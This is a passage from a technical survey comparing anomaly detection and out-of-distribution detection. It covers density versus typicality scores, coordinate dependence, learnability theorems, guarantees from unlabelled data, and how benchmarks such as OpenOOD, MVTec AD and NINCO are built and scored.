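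Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, show how much a better guess can help. They used 30 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and treated each class in turn as normal and the others as anomalies. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate the normal class from random photographs of things outside those 30 classes. With only 64 of these photographs, the classifier beat the previous best method's average AUROC of 85.7%, and with the full collection it reached 97.7%.

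Random photographs are a good guess at p_out in this test because the anomalies are also photographs of ordinary objects. Such photographs might help much less with scratches on nuts, and the paper recommends harder benchmarks such as MVTec AD, a collection of industrial defects.

### One problem or two

This link is the best mathematical reason to treat anomaly detection and OOD detection as one problem, differing only in what they assume about the alternative distribution. Anomaly detection by low density becomes OOD detection with a default assumption about that distribution. OOD detectors that learn only from ID data also rely on an assumption about it, though often an implicit one. For almost any score S(x), multiplying p_in(x) by a suitable increasing function of S(x) gives an OOD distribution for which S(x) is the best possible score. With surprisal, that function can be 1/p_in(x),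 which gives the uniform distribution again.

But the two problems differ in which alarms are mistakes. Flagging a sound nut with a tint beyond ±1.96 is correct under the density definition but a false alarm for OOD detection. The opposite is true of the stuck sensor, because its readings are all OOD but none are in the set A.

Anyone who knows p can decide whether x belongs to A, because membership depends only on x. But whether an input is OOD depends on its source, and even someone who knows both distributions can't always tell the source from x. In the first example, the two curves have the same density at x = 1, so if both sources are equally common, an input of 1 is equally likely to have come from either. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can avoid errors when OOD inputs can fall where ID inputs also occur.

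A wrong model of the ID data can detect OOD inputs better than the correct one, although it can't be better at finding the set A. In the N(2, 1) example, if the engineers mistakenly centre their model of the ID data at −1 instead of 0, it assigns a lower density to inputs on the right, and the AUROC of the density score rises from 0.855 to 0.919. Zhang and colleagues observed the same effect with images. They treated a trained image generator as the true ID source and briefly trained a second model on its output. The second model separated the generator's images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density.

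The argument for treating out-of-distribution detection and anomaly detection as one problem is about how to rank inputs. The two are exactly equivalent in that respect, but they use the ranking for different purposes. Engineers can reuse a score from one problem in the other, but they have to measure its errors again.

### How coordinates change density

Low density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose the natural logarithms of card payments, measured in hundreds of euros, follow a standard normal distribution. A bank can look for unusual payments on the logarithmic scale or in euros.

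| Payment | Density on the logarithmic scale | Density in hundreds of euros |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 0.028 | 0.282 |
| €600 | 0.080 | 0.013 |

The €10 payment is in a sparser region than the €600 payment on the logarithmic scale, but in a denser one in euros. Two detectors that each have a perfect model of these payments can therefore flag different ones. With α = 5%, a detector that uses logarithms flags payments below about €14 or above about €710, so it flags the €10 payment and accepts the €600 one. A detector that uses euros flags payments below about €2.61 or above about €519, so it accepts the €10 payment and flags the €600 one.

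The reason is that density measures probability per unit of length, area or volume, and changing the scale stretches some regions and squeezes others. If z = f(x) is the new coordinate for one measurement, then

p_new(z) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the local amount of stretching. Le Lan and Dinh take this to its extreme by letting f(x) be the share of the data below x. For the tints of sound nuts, a tint of 0 becomes 0.5 and a tint of 3 becomes 0.99865. The amount of stretching now equals the old density, so the new density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. No tint is in a low-density region any more, although each new value corresponds to exactly one old value and no information has disappeared.

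The same approach works with several measurements. It replaces each coordinate with the share of cases that have a lower value, among those that match on the earlier coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh require the original density to be positive throughout a region without holes or dents. They show that, under similar conditions, other changes of coordinates can give the points almost any chosen ranking by density. With two or more measurements, a transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlying one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A designer therefore can't solve the problem just by training a network to turn its data into a standard bell curve.

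Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomaly detector, like a classifier with unlimited data, should give an object the same label however someone records it, as long as the recording loses no information. Detection by density violates this principle, but the likelihood ratio satisfies it because a change of coordinates multiplies p_out and p_in by the same factor, which then cancels. Smola, Song and Teo (2009), in *Relative Novelty Detection*, had already noted that the search for low-density regions depends on the underlying measure of the space, the rule that assigns a volume to each region.

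One reply is that the choice of coordinates reflects legitimate knowledge. A bank that uses logarithms has decided that halving a payment is as large a change as doubling it. A factory that measures tint on a scale where equal steps look equally large to customers has made a similar decision. In classification, enough labels can correct a poor choice of scale. An anomaly detector without labels has no comparable way to correct one, so it is not clear that the principle should apply to it. The transformation that makes a density uniform is also artificial, because building it requires already knowing that density.

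This reply makes density-based detection defensible when someone can explain the choice of coordinates. But euros and their logarithms are both natural scales, and they lead to opposite alarms. For photographs, the default coordinates are pixel values, and cameras and file formats were not designed to give unusual objects low density. Le Lan and Dinh accept the use of prior knowledge but want designers to state it openly, for instance by choosing a background distribution for the denominator of a density ratio.

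Zhang and colleagues instead reply that an input the in-distribution process can never produce has zero density in any coordinates. If the nut line can never produce a glove, no change of scale can make a glove look ordinary. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels makes every image possible, and that trained density models spread some probability over the whole space. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether two image distributions overlap. Even if they are right about impossible inputs, their reply doesn't help with rare in-distribution inputs, which have density above zero by definition, so whether a small payment counts as rare still depends on the scale.

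### Density and typicality

In high dimensions, random samples can almost never fall near the point where their distribution is densest. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, as a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels does, and each number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. But a random image is typically at a distance of about √3072, or 55.4, from the centre, and nearly all images lie between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a distance of 55.4, but the region around the centre has so little volume that practically no image falls there.

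Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose a different score. The average surprisal of a distribution is its entropy, H. An input is typical if its surprisal is close to H, and the score measures the gap:

T(x) = |−log p(x) − H|.

A typicality test can flag an input because its density is too low or too high. Nalisnick and colleagues turned to typicality because trained image models sometimes assign higher density to unrelated images than to their training images.

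Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In their example, each entry in a sequence of ones and zeros has a 75% chance of being a one. With 100 entries, typical sequences have about 75 ones, so the sequence of 100 ones is not typical. But it is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the sequence of all ones gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. The fact that the typical set is small and contains nearly all the probability therefore doesn't justify excluding the sequence of all ones.

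The objection shows that the idea of OOD detection alone doesn't justify using typicality. The usefulness of typicality, like that of low density, depends on which OOD inputs arrive. For a standard bell curve in one dimension, T(x) equals |x² − 1|/2, so the most typical values are 1 and −1. On the stuck sensor, using T(x) raises AUROC from 0.063 to about 0.78, but at a 5% false alarm rate it still catches practically nothing. A reading at the centre scores only 0.5, while readings far from the centre can score much higher, so the detector doesn't flag the centre until the false alarm rate reaches about 16%.

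Both scores fail to detect some OOD data. In one example, Zhang and colleagues take points from a two-dimensional bell curve and move each one onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. Density depends only on that distance, so the moved points have the same densities as the ID points, and both scores have an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would catch every moved point and almost never raise a false alarm.

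### One input and a batch

Information theory defines typicality for sequences of inputs, and Nalisnick and colleagues designed their test for batches. The test averages the surprisal over M inputs and flags the whole batch if the average is too far from H. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from ID data that the model did not train on.

The stuck sensor shows how much batching can help. For ID readings, the average of x² over a batch of ten is usually near 1, and a detector that flags averages below about 0.16 or above about 1.84 gives false alarms on 5% of batches. For the stuck sensor, the average is around 0.01, so the detector catches practically every batch. The same score caught practically nothing when applied to single readings at the same false alarm rate.

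Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar improvement with images. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But larger batches don't always help. The test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with other classes. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave images of letters almost the same range of densities as the clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of batches of 25. As with the points on the diagonal, a larger batch doesn't help when the densities hardly differ.

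In these tests, every image in a batch came from the same source. A factory can use a batch test to detect a failed camera, but one glove among 25 nuts may barely change the average, and the test doesn't identify which photograph shows the glove. The size sorter needs a separate decision for each photograph.

Scott and Blanchard describe a way to use many inputs to improve decisions about single ones. Suppose engineers have a clean ID sample and a second, unlabelled sample in which an unknown share π of the inputs is OOD. If p_mix is the density of the second sample, then

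p_mix(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x).

As long as π is above zero, the left side ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. If the sensor sticks for 10% of readings, p_mix is 1.9 times p_in at 0 and 0.9 times p_in at 1. A single reading of 0 looks normal, but with many readings the engineers can measure the excess near 0 without labels. They can then flag individual readings there.

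If the unlabelled sample contains no OOD inputs, the ratio is 1 everywhere and gives no ranking. To handle this, Scott and Blanchard add a small share of uniformly distributed artificial points to the sample, which restores the low-density rule. When real OOD inputs are present, they outnumber the artificial points in a large enough sample, so the uniform guess has little effect.

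## What can be guaranteed without examples of the inputs sought

The calculations so far assumed that the relevant densities were known. In practice, a detector learns from a finite sample, usually of ordinary data only. A large enough sample of this kind is sufficient for finding low-density inputs, but finding inputs from an unknown source also requires added assumptions or more data.

### Low-density inputs

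The level set that holds the densest 95% of sound nuts runs from −1.96 to 1.96 for tint. An estimate of this set is consistent if the share of nuts that fall in the estimated set or the true set, but not both, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. For tint, engineers could use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their sample as the two ends, which requires no defective nuts. Each end has a standard error of about 0.08 with 1,000 nuts and about 0.008 with 100,000.

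Estimating a whole density becomes much harder as the number of measurements per data point grows. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, note that the error of a common method shrinks as N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the sample size and d the number of measurements. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 18 times as much data with one measurement, 3,200 times with ten and 32 trillion times with fifty. The paper tries to explain why detectors nonetheless often do well on data with dozens of measurements.

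Its explanation is that many detectors don't estimate a density at every point. They estimate how often the data fall into each of a limited collection of regions, or patterns, such as "tint between 2 and 3". Siddiqui and colleagues divide the probability P(h) of a pattern h by its probability U(h) under a reference distribution, usually a uniform one:

f(h) = P(h) / U(h).

A pattern is rare if f(h) ≤ τ, where τ is now a threshold for this ratio. No finite sample can settle cases arbitrarily close to the threshold, so the definition of success includes a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector must flag every input that falls in a rare pattern and accept every input whose patterns all have f(h) above τ + ε. Either answer is acceptable in between. For a finite collection of |H| patterns, the proof shows that this sample size is enough:

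N ≥ 2 / (ε² · U_min²) · ln(2|H| / δ),

where U_min is the smallest U(h) in the collection.

Suppose the engineers divide the tint scale from −5 to 5 into ten equal ranges, so that U(h) is 0.1 for each. They choose τ = 0.25, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The formula then requires about 4,800 nuts.

| Tint, in either direction from 0 | Share of nuts in each range | f(h) | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
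| 0 to 1 | 34.1% | 3.41 | accept |
| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 1.36 | accept |
| 2 to 3 | 2.1% | 0.21 | flag |
| 3 to 4 | 0.13% | 0.013 | flag |
| 4 to 5 | 0.003% | 0.0003 | flag |

This guarantee covers only rarity. The detector will flag every sound nut with a tint beyond ±2, which is about one in 22. It will also accept practically all readings from the stuck sensor in the previous section, because they are close to 0. Siddiqui and colleagues, who share Dietterich's definition of an anomaly, treat rarity only as a measurable substitute for being an anomaly.

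Siddiqui and colleagues tested detectors on three datasets with 9, 10 and 50 measurements per item, and performance levelled off at around 1,000 training items on all three. But on one dataset, a scoring method got steadily worse as the sample grew. On another, the simplest patterns still beat more complex ones after performance had levelled off. They attribute both results to a mismatch between rare patterns and the items the benchmark labels as anomalies.

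The usual statement of the theorem also leaves out U_min, which matters when there are many measurements. If each pattern were a box one unit wide on ten such scales, U_min would be 10⁻¹⁰ and the formula would require about 2 × 10²² nuts. The result therefore helps explain good performance only for detectors whose patterns are fairly large, for example because each restricts only a few measurements.

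### Inputs from another source

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, sought a guarantee about the source itself. In their set-up, a domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD. The learner is given the set of possible domains but not which one applies. It receives n labelled ID examples and returns a rule that classifies ID inputs and rejects OOD ones.

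Detection is learnable if some learner's average error comes within ε(n) of the error of the best available rule, where n is the number of training examples and ε(n) is the same for every possible domain and shrinks to zero as n grows. The share π of OOD inputs at test time is unknown, so the learner has to succeed for every value of π. Fang and colleagues note that the problem becomes semantic anomaly detection when there is only one ID class, so their results apply to both fields.

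An example with two images shows why overlap makes this impossible. Suppose a camera can produce only images *a* and *b*. ID inputs are always *a*, while OOD inputs are *a* half the time and *b* half the time. Rejecting *b* is clearly right, so the only remaining decision is whether to reject *a*.

| Decision about *a* | Error rate | If π = 0.1 | If π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | π/2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
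| reject | 1 − π | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Accepting *a* is better when π is below 2/3, and rejecting it is better above that. But the training data consist of copies of *a* whatever π is, so no learner can make the right choice in both cases, and more copies don't help. The general proof uses the same idea. Any learner's average error changes linearly as π goes from 0 to 1, but the lowest possible error here rises to 1/3 and then falls, so the two can't be equal for every π.

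Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the problem remains with AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on π. As with the tints, the best ranking depends on which OOD inputs arrive. If ID inputs are *a* or *b* with equal probability, ranking *a* as more suspicious than *b* gives an AUROC of 0.75 when OOD inputs are always *a*, but 0.25 when they are always *b*.

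OOD inputs can be hard to detect even when no input belongs to both the ID and OOD sources. Suppose the ID source produces a million different images equally often and the learner has seen 1,000 of them. Any other image could be a rare ID image that the learner has not yet seen, or an OOD image. If the number of possible images is finite, the learner would eventually see nearly all the ID ones. But if it is infinite, and the only restriction on the two distributions is that they do not overlap, every finite sample remains compatible with infinitely many domains.

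*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* quantifies this failure. If a fraction π of inputs is OOD, no learner can guarantee an average error below π(1 − π) for all such domains, even if it knows π. When 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 0.09, compared with an error of 0.10 for a rule that accepts every input.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues prove that common neural-network detectors can learn every domain in which in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, far too many for the condition to help in collecting a training set.

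Restricting the domains gives more useful results. If the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest ID error and also to the lowest OOD error for every OOD distribution that might accompany that ID distribution. The two-image example with π fails this condition because no rule does both.

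Another restriction is a minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs, which is one way to formalize far-OOD detection. Suppose every foreign object's reading lies more than 1 unit from any reading a sound nut can have. The detector can then accept whatever lies within 1 unit of a training nut and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign object, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. If the readings of sound nuts span at most 10 units, 368 training nuts keep the expected false alarm rate below 1%. The calculation divides the span into ten cells and bounds the probability that a new nut falls in a cell with no training nut. If each nut has ten measurements, each with the same span, the same argument needs about 10¹⁵ cells, so the bound becomes useless unless the nuts occupy a much smaller region.

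The 2025 paper also shows that some negative results depend on how strict the definition is. Fang and colleagues require one sample size that works for every domain. A weaker definition lets the required amount of ID data vary by domain. With a known minimum distance, detection always meets the weaker definition, but it meets the stricter one only under a further condition, such as a known limit on the span of the ID data.

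Near-OOD detection is also possible in theory. If the ID density can't change too abruptly and ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, the ID density must be low near any OOD region. A learner can estimate the density and accept only the regions where it is high enough. The low-density rule of anomaly detection provably solves OOD detection here, but only because the assumptions rule out cases like the stuck sensor.

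The paper also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the set of available rules is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and includes a perfect rule. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except for a single number.

### Theorems and particular datasets

None of these theorems can be used to predict a detector's score on a benchmark. Learnability concerns a whole collection of possible domains, while a benchmark contains one ID dataset and a few OOD datasets. If the collection has only one pair of distributions and a perfect rule is available, an algorithm can meet the definition of learnability by ignoring its training data and returning that rule. A high AUROC on a few datasets therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems.

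A sample also cannot show which theorem applies. Fang and colleagues classify handwritten digits and photographs of objects as far-OOD because their labels and styles differ, and say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap. These judgements are reasonable, but nobody has measured the distance between the two distributions. The 2025 paper suggests that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and leaves identifying those properties to future work.

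### A guarantee from unlabelled data

The impossibility results assume that the learner sees only ID data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) adds a second, unlabelled sample that contains some inputs from new classes. Its motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects, where new samples include species missing from the training data and scientists may know roughly how common such species are.

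The method starts with any anomaly detector trained on the clean sample. Let F₀(u), F_m(u) and F_a(u) be the shares of clean inputs, unlabelled inputs and new-class inputs that score u or less. If π is the share of new-class inputs in the unlabelled sample, then

F_m(u) = (1 − π) · F₀(u) + π · F_a(u),

and therefore

F_a(u) = [F_m(u) − (1 − π) · F₀(u)] / π.

The engineers can estimate both quantities in the brackets without any labelled examples of a new class. Suppose they have 1,000 photographs of nuts and 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the belt, and know that 10% of the unlabelled ones show foreign objects. Of the unlabelled photographs, 815 score 5 or less. About 900 of the 1,000 unlabelled photographs show nuts, and 90% of nuts score 5 or less, which accounts for 810 of the 815. The other five must show foreign objects, and since there are 100 foreign objects, F_a(5) is 5%.

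| Score u | F₀(u), nuts | F_m(u), unlabelled | Estimated F_a(u), foreign objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.960 | 0.884 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.60 |

To catch 95% of foreign objects, the engineers choose the highest threshold at which F_a is no more than 0.05. That threshold is 5, and raising an alarm on scores above it also flags 10% of nuts.

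With samples this small, the estimate is rough. Chance differences of a dozen or so photographs are normal, and each photograph moves F_a by one percentage point because there are only 100 foreign objects. If the engineers aim to catch 95% of foreign objects and want to be 95% sure of catching at least 90%, the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires about 315,000 photographs in each sample. If only 1% of the unlabelled photographs showed foreign objects, it would require about 35 million.

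These figures are pessimistic. In simulations with 1,000 items in each sample, a 10% share of new-class items and a target of catching 98% of them, the method caught 96.0% on average and wrongly flagged 6.2% of ordinary items. With 100 items in each sample and a 1% share, it caught only 71.0%.

The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. If the engineers scored readings by surprisal, catching 95% of the stuck sensor's readings would require a threshold that also flagged 99.5% of good ones.

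An upper bound on the share π is enough to preserve the guarantee, as long as new-class inputs tend to score higher than ordinary ones, but a loose bound can cause many more false alarms. If the engineers assumed 11% foreign objects instead of 10%, the highest safe threshold in the table would fall from 5 to 2, and false alarms would rise from 10% to 50%. On real datasets, Liu and colleagues found that overestimating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

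The two samples don't determine the true share. A belt with 20% foreign objects, half of which score exactly like nuts, would produce the same two score distributions as a belt with 10% foreign objects that all score like the other half. In a later version of the work, Liu and colleagues tested nine methods of estimating the share for cases where no bound is known, but any such method needs some assumption to distinguish the two belts.

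The guarantee also requires future foreign objects to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample. Liu and colleagues accept this assumption for insect surveys but say it makes no sense against an adversary, who can change tactics after the engineers set the threshold.

### Contaminated training data

An anomaly detector trained on contaminated data also learns from a mixture, but without a clean sample to compare it with. If p⁺ is the density of normal data, p⁻ the density of anomalies and π the share of anomalies, the detector learns from

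p(x) = (1 − π) · p⁺(x) + π · p⁻(x).

Whether contamination does harm depends on where the anomalies fall. Suppose 10% of the training nuts have a coating fault that spreads their tints evenly from −5 to 5. This adds only 0.1 to f(h) in every range of the earlier table. The ranges beyond ±3 remain rare, so the detector still flags them.

If the fault instead gives all the faulty nuts a tint close to 4.5, f(h) for the range from 4 to 5 rises from 0.0003 to 1.0. That is above τ + ε, so the theorem guarantees that the detector will accept the faulty nuts. The theorem still holds, because these tints are common in the data.

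No better algorithm can solve this from the same data. A second factory could deliberately give 10% of its nuts this tint for one customer. Its tints would have the same distribution p(x), so any sample would be equally likely to come from either factory. Any detector must then treat the cluster the same way for both factories, and it will be wrong about one of them. A density estimate can show that the cluster exists, but whether its nuts are faulty or a normal variety depends on how p(x) divides into p⁺ and p⁻, which p(x) alone doesn't determine.

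Knowing that π is 10% would not be enough either, because the faulty nuts could be a different group that makes up the same share of the sample. The engineers could assume that sound nuts form a single cluster, but they would then mark the second factory's special order as faulty. Without that assumption, they need information from outside the sample, such as an inspector's verdict on a few nuts with a tint of 4.5.

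## How the tests are built and scored

The theorems don't determine which unusual inputs a detector will meet, so benchmark designers have to choose some. Researchers in the two fields choose them differently.

### Five recipes

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. In the one-class setup, a detector trains on the 5,000 cat images and then has to separate the 1,000 cat test images from the 9,000 test images of the other nine classes. Researchers usually repeat this with each class as the normal one.

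In the split-class recipe, which is common in open-set recognition, a classifier learns six of the ten classes and the other four appear only in the test. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, recommend holding out one class at a time as the anomaly and training the detector on the other nine. With the same 10,000 test photographs, anomalies make up 90% of the test under the one-class recipe and 10% under theirs.

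When OOD researchers use all ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and take the OOD images from other datasets, the share of OOD images in a test depends on the size of those datasets. *OpenOOD* combines the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 5,640 photographs of textures in one test and about 35,200 photographs of places in another, so the OOD share is 36% in the first and 78% in the second.

Tests that use annotated defects usually run on MVTec AD, because CIFAR-10 has no defect annotations. MVTec AD has 15 categories of objects and textures, with 3,629 images for training and validation and 1,725 for testing. Detectors learn one category at a time from defect-free images. Annotators have marked the defective pixels in the test images, so detectors can be scored at the pixel level.

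The last method mixes a few unlabelled outliers into the training data, such as some dogs among the cats. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) defines the amount of outliers in two ways, as a share of the final mixture and as a percentage of the clean data. If the clean data is 5,000 cat images, adding 10% means adding 500 dog images, which make up 9.09% of the mixture. The paper also removes the added images from the test set, because the detector could otherwise be tested on anomalies it had already stored as normal.

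| Rule | One class against the rest | Split classes | Other datasets as OOD | Annotated defects | Outliers mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels in training | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anomalies in training | none | none | none, except with outlier exposure | none | a small, unlabelled share |
| Share of anomalies in the test | 90% with CIFAR-10 | 40% or 10% with CIFAR-10 | 36% and 78% in the examples above | set by the images collected | often below 10% |
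| ID accuracy counts | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Localization counts | no | no | no | often | no |
| Usual metrics | AUROC, AUPR | AUROC, AUPR, ID accuracy | AUROC, FPR95, AUPR, ID accuracy | image-level and pixel-level AUROC, AU-PRO | AUROC, average precision |
| Data for tuning | no common rule | known classes only, in the stricter tests | a separate OOD set in some benchmarks | defect-free images | no labels in principle, but some tests use them |

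Individual papers often depart from these rules. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), for example, uses seven datasets in which anomalies make up between 0.03% and 7.15% of the data. It trains each detector on 60% of the normal data and tests it on the remaining normal data and all the anomalies. In the dataset with the largest share of anomalies, this split raises their share from 7.15% of the full dataset to about 16% of the test set.

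### Why the share of anomalies matters

Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs. If π is the share of anomalies among all inputs, then

precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)).

For 100,000 inputs, this gives:

| Share of anomalies | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
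| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

AUROC is the same in all four rows because it depends only on the true and false positive rates. Each rate is calculated within one group of inputs, so the size of the other group doesn't affect it.

If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a bank whose detector catches 95% of frauds and flags 5% of legitimate payments has to investigate about 54 alarms for each fraud it finds. For half the alarms to be real, with 95% of frauds still caught, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, say that fraud detectors have to put precision first because the volume of data is high and each investigation costs money. In a factory, the cost of a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged part. Inspecting it again may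 be cheap, but at the same false positive rate, a factory that scrapped every flagged part would throw away 5% of its sound ones.

A detector can do well on a balanced test but badly when anomalies are rare. Suppose detector A ranks 90% of the anomalies above every ordinary input and scatters the other 10% at random among the ordinary inputs, while detector B ranks all the anomalies just below the most suspicious 5% of ordinary inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. In a test with 1,000 anomalies and 1,000 ordinary inputs, B catches every anomaly with only 50 false alarms. With 100 anomalies among 100,000 inputs, A can catch 90 of them without a false alarm, but B raises 4,995 false alarms before it catches any.

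FPR95, as most OOD benchmarks use it, has a similar weakness because its threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs. If one input in a thousand is OOD, even a detector with a perfect FPR95 of 0 has a precision of only 2% at that threshold. The detector might still catch every OOD input at a threshold that rejects fewer ID inputs, but FPR95 doesn't measure that.

Ahmed and Courville therefore leave out AUROC and report average precision. Röchner and colleagues still prefer AUROC when the main danger is a missed anomaly, as in medical diagnosis. Since average precision changes with the mix of inputs, it is safer to calculate precision from the test's true and false positive rates and the share of anomalies expected in use. This needs many ordinary test inputs, because even with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a false positive rate of 0.1% is based on only ten false positives.

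### Telling datasets apart

Dietterich considers cross-dataset tests easier than split-class tests because datasets differ in their overall image statistics, not only in their classes. Cross-dataset tests also rarely match a real use. A classifier trained on handwritten digits to read postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing, although lighting and cameras do change. Dietterich thinks these tests appeal to researchers partly because they are convenient, since researchers can download a trained classifier and try it on another dataset.

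Ahmed and Courville tested this objection with a deliberately crude detector. It models the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 as a mixture of three bell curves and does not use shapes. Its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five common cross-dataset tests. It reached only 58% on the fifth, a set of cropped scenes, but a simple measure of how many edges an image contains reached about 87.5%. When the anomalies were instead a held-out class of CIFAR-10, the pixel model averaged 11.17%, compared with about 10% for random scores.

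A detector can therefore score well on the cross-dataset tests without being able to recognise a new kind of object. Ahmed and Courville add that a practical system should usually ignore changes in cameras or image compression, so a test that rewards detecting them may favour the wrong detector.

*OpenOOD* answers that recent work concentrates on near-OOD sets, which it describes as differing from the ID data only in their classes. It also points out that splitting a dataset's classes leaves researchers with a non-standard classifier, trained on only part of the dataset. But a near-OOD set can still be easy to tell apart from the ID data. For handwritten digits, the near-OOD sets in *OpenOOD* include Fashion-MNIST, the pictures of clothing that Dietterich uses as an example of an unrealistic test.

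A stronger test takes its ID and OOD images from the same source. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 classes, as ID data and takes 31,807 OOD images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection gathered by the same procedure. One detector, ASH-B, beat the simplest baseline by 5.5 points of AUROC on OOD images from another source but was 0.3 points behind it on ImageNet-OOD.

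To avoid ambiguous labels, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed every class of living thing from the OOD set. For example, the class "herbivore" includes cattle, an ID class, but the label hierarchy doesn't link the two. The resulting test is cleaner, but it can't measure how well a detector recognises a new species, one of the main practical uses Ahmed and Courville have in mind. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) stays even closer to the ID data by drawing its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set.

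### OOD images that contain ID objects

ImageNet-1K has 1,000 ID classes, so it is hard to find photographs that show none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and left out unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Share of images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
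| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps come from the labels. For instance, the Places set has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

The overlap limits the best possible score. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of images with ID objects would reject every true OOD image. On SSB-hard, it would still accept 0.95 × 41.6%, or about 40%, of the supposed OOD images, so its FPR95 would be about 40% instead of 0. Its AUROC would be about 0.79 if the mislabelled images scored like other ID images.

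The overlap can also reward a weaker classifier. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong classifier recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ID class, and accepted the image. The benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker classifier classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the system rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as a success. Removing the mislabelled images from the Species sample improved FPR95 by 33.2% for a detector that measures distance from the training data and by 25.6% for one that uses the classifier's confidence, so the overlap had distorted the comparison between the two detectors as well as their scores.

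Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They conclude that nobody can build a clean and difficult OOD set without such checks, because automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD, by Zhang and colleagues, uses NINCO and SSB-hard as its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

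A similar mistake can occur when a class labelled as OOD is in the model's training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports this error in one of its own tests. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar and scored 0.326, below chance. When the test was repeated with the class left out of training, the detector scored 0.911 on it.

An OOD set can also be too near the in-distribution data to be useful. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, argue that some benchmarks are trivial while others include OOD images that are practically undetectable. They blame the vague definition of semantic shift, which lets designers build either kind. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky excluded pairs such as violas and violins because people can hardly tell them apart without comparing their sizes side by side.

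### Ordinary objects as anomalies

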